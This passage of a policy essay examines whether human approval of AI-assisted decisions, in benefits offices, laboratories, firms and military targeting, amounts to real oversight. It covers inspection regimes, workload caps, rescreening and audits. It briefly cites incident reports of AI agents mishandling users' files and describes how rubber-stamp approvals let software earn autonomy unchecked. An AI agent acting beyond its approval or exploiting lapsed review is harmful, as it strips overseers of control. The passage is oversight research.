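Armies could seal target files in the same way as video, because a hash function works on any file. Opening the files later would be harder, because they can reveal informants or methods of interception that a state wants to protect for decades, while video of an attack may lose its military value within months. A file on a target for a possible future war has to stay secret until that war. Several people may also have approved different parts of a file, so the treaty would have to specify whose judgement it required.

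Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty in an extreme form. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use them, but did not create a way to verify this. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* describes armed forces rapidly bringing AI into military operations, potentially including nuclear command and control. A rival cannot sample past launch approvals because there are none. Even if it were certain that only a president may order a launch, it would not know how much software had shaped the warning the president received.

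### Objections to inspection

States' published objections concern secrecy, trust and whether any new rule is needed. A government that accepts no new obligation has no reason to accept inspectors to enforce one. JURIST reports that at the November 2026 review conference, the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons.

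Secrecy is probably the most serious obstacle. In Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, a commentator named Jin argues that military AI involves such sensitive secrets that any international rule would be extremely difficult to verify and enforce. Jin adds that each side fears its adversaries will break the rules or benefit from them without complying. This is an outsider's explanation of why the United States and China did not sign, and their officials might give a different one in private.

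Russia has objected to general verification measures most explicitly in the case of nuclear weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2024) rejected "universal" transparency and disarmament verification measures because they touch on highly sensitive aspects of national security, which it would discuss only when negotiating a specific agreement. In a separate document, Russia called work on practical verification tools premature and even counterproductive because states have not yet agreed on the underlying concepts. The same reasoning would apply to recordings from drones, though Russia might view them differently.

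American officials have instead started with the question of verification. Altmann quotes the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US government, as calling arms control of AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable", though the commission did recommend looking for technical means of verification. Both sides can avoid starting if one government wants an agreement before it will discuss the tools and another wants the tools before it will consider an agreement. Altmann also observes that states have sometimes used alleged unverifiability as a pretext for opposing arms control they disliked for other reasons.

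Sealed records partly answer the objection about secrecy, because the state keeps its recordings and releases only a selection, months later. They do not help when a state refuses all outside scrutiny. Gubrud and Altmann wanted non-governmental organisations to monitor compliance independently, as they do for landmines. According to a machine-made transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Russia's delegate told the expert group in August 2026 that Russia's agreement to the procedure for including such organisations would lapse if they made accusations against states.

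Public statements may not reveal what would change a government's mind. For *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Blanchard and Goussac (2025) confidentially interviewed representatives of states from every UN regional group. They found that governments weigh many detailed considerations but rarely express them publicly, so the public debate can look like a simple choice for or against a binding treaty. They also describe trust between states as eroded. Altmann's suggestion for the period before a treaty is modest enough to try in these conditions. A trusted intermediary could hold the fingerprints, and a state accused of an unlawful attack could choose to release the recording and have the intermediary confirm that it was authentic.

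### Rival firms

A company that doubts a competitor's claim of human review is better placed to have it checked than a state that doubts a rival state's claim, because both companies answer to courts and regulators. Under the GDPR, data-protection authorities can order a company to hand over information and give them access to its premises and equipment. A competitor lacks these powers but can complain to an authority that has them. In the United States, a company can also sue a competitor for false advertising if the claim misleads customers and the company loses business as a result.

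Lawsuits have already compelled more evidence than a treaty body could expect to receive. Uber could not win its Dutch appeal without explaining what its reviewers did, and the plaintiffs in the Cigna case obtained internal documents and questioned witnesses under oath. An opponent with such access can compare the approval log with the staff rota and the testimony, and ask an approver why she refused nothing in a given month.

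Penalties for firms can still be too small to deter cheating. A breach of the GDPR's article on automated decisions carries a fine of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If a company saves €5 million a year by dropping its reviews and would be fined €20 million if caught, it profits on average as long as the chance of a fine is below 25 per cent a year. The maximum is much higher for a large company, but regulators do not always impose it.

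Insiders can raise the chance of detection considerably if the company chose nominal approval deliberately, but they won't report it if checking has lapsed gradually and they believe they are still doing it. Suppose 50 approvers know that nobody reads the files. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reporting this in a given period, the chance that at least one does is 4.9 per cent, just below the threshold in the original calculation. If each has a 1 in 100 chance, it is 39 per cent. Former employees helped to expose Cigna's practice, and the mortgage signers confirmed theirs when lawyers asked. Gubrud and Altmann would require soldiers and citizens to report violations, but a soldier who reveals how an army selects targets may go to prison for disclosing secrets.

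A court can only order a company to hand over records that exist. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems in areas such as hiring and welfare to log events automatically, and remote biometric identification systems to record who checked each match. Organisations that use high-risk systems must keep the logs for at least six months, which is short compared with a lawsuit such as the Cigna case, which will have lasted more than four years by its trial date. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence once it expects a lawsuit, but a company that deleted its logs on schedule before anyone suspected a problem may have done nothing wrong.

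A court could order a company that supplies targeting software to produce its contracts, test results and design documents, but the army using the software usually holds the records of who approved each target. In the United States, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep such evidence out of a lawsuit, even when the supplier is willing to provide it.

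## Writing the rule so that empty approval shows

A court or regulator can only demand records that exist, and whoever drafts an approval rule can decide which records an organisation must keep. The drafter can also make it harder to approve a case without judging it. Most ways of doing this take staff time, and some have made no difference in trials.

### A cap on cases per approver

The simplest measure is to limit how many cases one person may handle in a day. American laboratories have long worked under such a limit when screening cervical smears, where most slides are normal and the screener has to notice the few that are not. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* traces the limit to a 1987 exposé of "Pap mills", laboratories that rushed the work. Roberson (2012) quotes the federal rule, which sets an absolute maximum of 100 slides in 24 hours that "must not be employed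 as an individual's performance target".

The New York State Department of Health's *Clinical Laboratory Standards of Practice* (2026) sets a lower maximum of 80 slides over at least eight hours. Only hours spent examining slides count, so someone who screens for four hours may examine at most 40. The maximum applies to a screener's combined work at all laboratories, and each laboratory must record slides and hours. An inspector can therefore calculate the time per case from records the rule requires. In August 2026 the department proposed raising the maximum to 100.

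*Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) tested what happens when screeners speed up. Three screeners used a machine that selects 22 areas of each slide for a person to check. Over eight weeks, the researchers encouraged them to go from an average of 87 slides a day to 118. The time per slide fell from 5.0 to 3.7 minutes, and the share of slides they found abnormal fell from 10.4 to 8.3 per cent (the counts for the individual screeners give 8.6). The drop in the most serious findings was small enough to be chance. The screeners said they had ignored subtle signs that would normally have made them examine the whole slide, and that they sometimes could not tell whether they had seen yeast on the current slide or two slides earlier. Three people are too few to show where a limit should be, but Elsheikh reports that another study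 had similar results.

Regulators had nevertheless allowed up to 200 slides a day with this machine. Some of the supporting figures were extrapolated. The manufacturer's trial listed one screener at 230 slides a day by scaling the rate from 4.5 hours of work up to eight. According to CAP Today, a slide now counts as half if the screener looks at the machine's selection and sees nothing abnormal. The official limit is still 100, but a screener can review 200 such slides before reaching it. A drafter who wants a cap to last should therefore specify how machine-assisted cases count.

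A cap also leaves the excess cases waiting. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that limiting review time limits the reviewer's load but does not keep the queue short. If a proper review in the 400-a-day office takes ten minutes, rather than the five assumed earlier, one approver can handle 48 files in eight hours. With one approver and a cap of 48, the office's backlog grows by 352 files a day. People waiting for their money will complain about the backlog, whereas nobody outside the office would notice 352 unread approvals. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), would require an overloaded system to slow down, pause low-priority AI agents or bring in more reviewers.

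### The approver's answer before the machine's

A rule can require approvers to record their own answer before the software shows its recommendation. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this because it prevents anchoring and leaves a record that auditors can examine.

That record can expose nominal approval even if nobody knows which recommendations are wrong. Suppose the machine recommends payment in 70 per cent of cases and refusal in the rest. An approver who enters "pay" every time without reading will match the machine in 70 files out of 100. One who reads the files and is right 95 per cent of the time will match it in about 93. An inspector could see the difference within a day. The method fails if every case in the queue has the same recommendation, as with Cigna's batches of denials, because the approver knows the machine's answer in advance. It also fails if the approver can find the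 recommendation on another screen or ask a different AI tool.

The measure may also improve decisions when the machine is wrong. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (Yan, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 240 trainee teachers. Two groups of 80 chose a teaching plan and a reason for it in 12 classroom scenarios, and an AI recommendation was wrong in six of them. When the advice was wrong, the group that answered before seeing it had 1.9 times the other group's odds of ending up with the right plan and reason. That would raise a 40 per cent chance of being right to about 56 per cent.

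When the advice was right, the group that answered first did slightly worse, though the difference could be chance. Even a small loss would matter in the 400-a-day office. Raising the catch rate from 40 to 56 per cent would stop 1.3 more errors a day, but if approvers also became half a percentage point more likely to reject a good recommendation, they would wrongly reject two more a day. Yan's trial was too small to rule out a loss of that size.

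*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes two experiments on legal judgements with a similar result. People who gave their verdicts before seeing wrong AI advice were more accurate than those who gave them afterwards. This shows that the advice made verdicts less accurate, but not that people who had already given a verdict would have kept it after seeing the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports another experiment, in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Three measures designed to make them think before accepting AI advice failed to reduce its influence.

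An easier variation is to have the machine describe a case without recommending anything. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who chose between medical and police help in mental health emergencies. Recommendations from a biased system made them choose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged features of the case, their decisions stayed as unbiased as they were without AI.

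### Reasons for agreeing as well as refusing

Some agencies require a written justification only when staff override the software, which makes agreement the easier choice. Requiring reasons for both agreement and overrides removes that imbalance, but at one minute per file, writing them would take the office six hours and 40 minutes a day, most of another employee's time.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they first had to consider why it might be wrong. But people often found the most effective measures frustrating or cumbersome, and too much interruption can make them perform worse. An approver under pressure will soon find a stock reason that fits every file, or have an AI tool write one.

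*Who Approved This?* (2026) describes how little can be learned from the records of a financial technology start-up that required approval for software changes. In one phase, 259 of 360 approvals came from the engineers' accounts, but AI agents had done part of the reviewing behind them. One engineer described having an agent read the change, checking its findings against real material, and then deciding, but the platform recorded only "approved". In two cases the engineer approved on a condition, but the platform recorded ordinary approvals and the company adopted the changes without meeting the condition.

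The same engineer said that the useful reviews had tested a claim against real data, and that re-approving unchanged code added little. Only two people answered the questions, so this is an illustration, but it suggests that a form should ask reviewers what evidence they checked. "The bank statement for March shows rent paid for this address" takes no longer to write than "the evidence supports the recommendation", and an auditor can check it against the file.

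### A second look at a random sample

New York's laboratories must have someone re-examine 10 per cent of the slides that a screener called negative. In the 400-a-day office, a similar rule would mean re-examining about 40 approved files a day. At ten minutes each, that would add six hours and 40 minutes of work.

*Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* reports that most American laboratories calculate from such rescreening that they find well over 95 per cent of abnormal slides, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80 per cent. Rescreening finds only about 30 per cent of the mildest abnormalities that the first screener missed, and none of the more serious ones.

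When the second reader misses errors, the first reader looks more accurate than they are. If a screener finds 80 of 100 abnormal slides and the second look finds 30 per cent of the other 20, the laboratory knows of only 86 abnormal slides and calculates that the screener found 93 per cent of them. In the benefits office, if an approver lets all eight errors through each day, a 10 per cent sample would contain an average of 0.8 of them. A second reader who finds 30 per cent of those would report one error about every four days, and the approver would look nearly perfect.

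Canadian and British laboratories have used a better order, in which the extra examination comes first. A second caseworker could review 40 random files before the approver sees them and keep the results secret. Any errors she finds would test the approver just as planted errors do, but they would be real. They would tend to be easier to spot, because she has to notice them herself, so the approver's measured catch rate would still be somewhat too high.

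According to *Technological advances*, laboratories in Wales gave every negative or inadequate slide a second look of about 60 seconds instead of re-reading 10 per cent at normal speed, because research had found the quick check as good at preventing missed cases. At least two laboratories mixed in known positive slides to test whether the quick check worked. Spending one minute on each of the office's 400 files would take as long as spending ten minutes on 40, but would catch only errors that are visible at a glance.

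### Practice without the machine

Rotation and practice address the loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues propose that approvers regularly do the underlying work unaided, move between tasks and take enforced breaks. Reid and colleagues recommend reserving a share of decisions for people. Neither group specifies how much practice is enough. The colonoscopy study described earlier suggests that skills may fade, but it does not show what would restore them.

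Having staff decide 20 random files a day from scratch, at 20 minutes each, would again take six hours and 40 minutes. The office could also compare their answers with the machine's to estimate how often each is wrong. But if the machine is more accurate than the staff, people whose files are decided without it may get worse decisions. Practice also doesn't ensure that staff pay attention when they use the software, and a caseworker who decides files very well without it may still click through 400 of them with it the next day.

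### Fewer approvals

The last measure is to require approval less often. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling people's files. User review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command without making clear what it would do to the files.

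Sending more cases to a person can let more errors through. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of cases and then gets steadily worse. If an approver catches 70 per cent of errors in 48 files but only 10 per cent in 400, reviewing the 48 catches more errors as long as they include at least two of the eight. The simulation assumes this decline instead of measuring it in people, so an office would have to find its own limit.

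At ten minutes a file, reviewing all 400 files takes 66 hours and 40 minutes and needs 8.3 approvers, while reviewing the riskiest 12 per cent, or 48 files, needs only one. The table uses the catch rates above and eight errors a day.

| Arrangement | Approvers | Errors caught per day | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person approves all 400 | 1 | 0.8 | Every file gets 72 seconds at most |
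| Full review of all 400 | 8.3 | 5.6 | Errors that a careful reader misses |
| Riskiest 48, if the ranking puts six errors among them | 1 | 4.2 | 352 files containing two errors |
| Riskiest 48, if the ranking is no better than chance | 1 | 0.7 | 352 files containing seven errors |
| No approval, with 48 random files audited | 1 | 0.7 | 352 files containing seven errors |

Reviewing only the riskiest files therefore takes an eighth of the work of full review and gives most of the benefit or almost none, depending on the ranking. If the machine supplies the ranking, its most confident mistakes will be at the bottom, where nobody looks. The office can guard against this by replacing ten of the 48 risky files each day with random ones from the rest. After 30 working days, the reviewers would have checked 300 random files. If they found no errors, and would have noticed any that were there, the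 office could be fairly confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unreviewed files were wrong.

Making the filter stricter quickly reduces the work it saves reviewers. In a simulation of a data-sharing network, *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) found that stricter screening of AI agents' drafts raised the share sent to human review from 36.8 to 71.1 per cent. At the highest volume, the network needed one approver for every 20 to 28 participants, so 5,000 participants would need about 180 to 250 approvers.

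*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes that a type of action should earn its way out of approval. The operator chooses a tolerable error rate, and the software may act alone after a long enough run of approvals with no rejection. For a tolerance of 2 per cent, the run is 149, because a system that is wrong 2 per cent of the time would produce one with a probability of only 5 per cent. Each rejection resets the count, so the expected number of approvals needed at that error rate is

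(1 − p^N) / ((1 − p) p^N)

where p is the chance that an action is sound and N is the length of the run. With p at 0.98 and N at 149, this gives about 965 approvals, the proposal's figure for changes to business logic. A tolerance of 10 per cent gives a run of 29 and about 202 approvals, its figure for changes to documentation.

The method works only if approvers check the files. An approver who accepted everything at 72 seconds a file would produce 149 approvals in a row in just under three hours, and the software would gain independence without anyone having checked its work. A rule of this type needs planted errors or an independent audit before approvals can count as evidence.

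### Green's case against approval rules

All of these measures assume that the rule should require approval. Green argues that legislators should stop relying on such rules to make an algorithm acceptable. If an algorithm is so unreliable that people must often override it, the agency should improve it or stop using it, because people tend to override algorithms in ways that make decisions worse. If the algorithm ignores something essential to the decision, a reviewer who gives too much weight to its output will not correct the omission.

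Green illustrates the problem with a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial risk score when sentencing, provided they kept their discretion. The court upheld the sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, since it can only improve sentencing by changing some of them. The court's safeguard required the score to improve sentencing without changing any sentence.

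After Detroit police arrested the wrong man based on a facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to use the system were more responsible than those who acted on the match.

Green would reverse the burden of proof. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all, considering whether some uses should be banned, how much the decision depends on individual discretion and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency planned to rely on human oversight, it would test the oversight with members of the public and then with practitioners, and keep monitoring it afterwards. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan. Where the decision needs little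 discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green accepts letting it decide mostly alone.

The 400-a-day office would then have to show, before launch, that its approvers catch errors at the speed it expects of them. It is better to find out then than after a scandal. But people may do well in a trial and become less careful later, and a council can approve a long technical report as carelessly as an officer approves a file. Delaying the launch also means more wrong decisions if caseworkers alone make more mistakes than the software does.

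The test is even harder for general-purpose AI. Relins and Birks (2026) argue in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* that there is no fixed set of correct outputs for measuring a model that summarises witness statements or drafts intelligence reports, and that good results on one task are weak evidence of how it will perform on the next. They recommend that police pause operational use until adequate evidence exists.

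### Declaring the automation

An organisation could instead admit that the machine decides and test it on that basis, as Anthropic did when it made an automated check the default in its programming agent. This is more honest, because nobody has to pretend that a click was a decision, and the organisation can spend the money on audits instead of paying people to click.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) describes a procedure for fraud departments. In each period, staff audit a random sample of cases, including ones the software would decide alone, and count only those whose true outcome has had time to emerge. They calculate a cautious upper estimate of the error rate and add an allowance for the age of the evidence. If the total exceeds a preset limit, the software is no longer allowed to decide cases alone, and they go back to people.

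In the 400-a-day office, 48 random audits a day would cover 960 files in 20 working days, including about 19 errors. Auditors who notice 70 per cent of errors would find about 13, and could estimate the error rate by correcting for the ones they missed. The audits would stop no more errors than reviewing 48 files chosen by a ranking that doesn't predict errors, but the office would know how many errors it was making. The weak point is the fallback to human approval, because the office would need 8.3 approvers on the day the software loses its permission and may have kept only one.

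### The case for keeping even weak approval

Defenders of approval rules can argue for keeping the rules even if approvers miss most errors. A person can be questioned, disciplined or prosecuted, while an AI, as Reid and colleagues observe, cannot be sanctioned or held answerable. The homeowners' lawyers exposed robo-signing because they could question a signer. Green would reply that the approver is the wrong person to hold responsible, and a law could require a senior official to answer for the whole system.

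Requiring human approval also slows decisions down. One person who spends 72 seconds on each file can approve at most 400 in an eight-hour day, even without reading them, while faulty software acting alone could cut off 40,000 families overnight. In a military crisis, the same kind of delay gives leaders time to reconsider before one strike leads to another. Engineers could build a delay into the software without an approver, but it would not give anyone a reason to use that time to reconsider.

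Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, accepts that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and wants them to redesign it. Under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether forces could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A lawful strike may still divide an alliance or anger a country whose help is needed for a peace settlement. Summers wants allied governments to agree now on which of these judgements must be left to people. This is a better argument for reserving a few important choices for people than for requiring a person to sign off on every target.

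The remaining argument for approvers is that they preserve the ability to stop the system. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to pause a workflow, withdraw an agent's access and reverse its actions. An office with a trained approver on duty can do this sooner than one that has to find somebody who remembers how the system works. This advantage shrinks as the approver's skills decay, and it is absent if the approver can only accept or reject single files.

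### Facts that would decide between them

Much of the dispute depends on how many errors approvers catch at their normal workload, compared with an automated check or an audit that costs the same. An office can measure this by planting errors. Green's claim that people cannot do the job would be wrong for that office if its approvers caught 70 per cent. If they caught only 10 per cent, defenders of human approval would have to rely on accountability, delay and the power to stop.

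Those benefits can be checked too. Disciplinary and court records show whether the managers who chose the system were blamed, or only the approver. Incident records show whether approvers halted a faulty system, and whether they did so sooner than an automatic limit would have. Green's claim that approval rules make bad algorithms acceptable is harder to test, but procurement documents may show whether an agency would have bought the software without the promise of human review.

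Declared automation depends on someone being able to discover the right answer afterwards and undo the harm. A benefits office can audit 48 payments and correct the mistakes the following week. An army can audit its strikes to learn how often it hit the wrong building, but it cannot undo the harm to the people inside.
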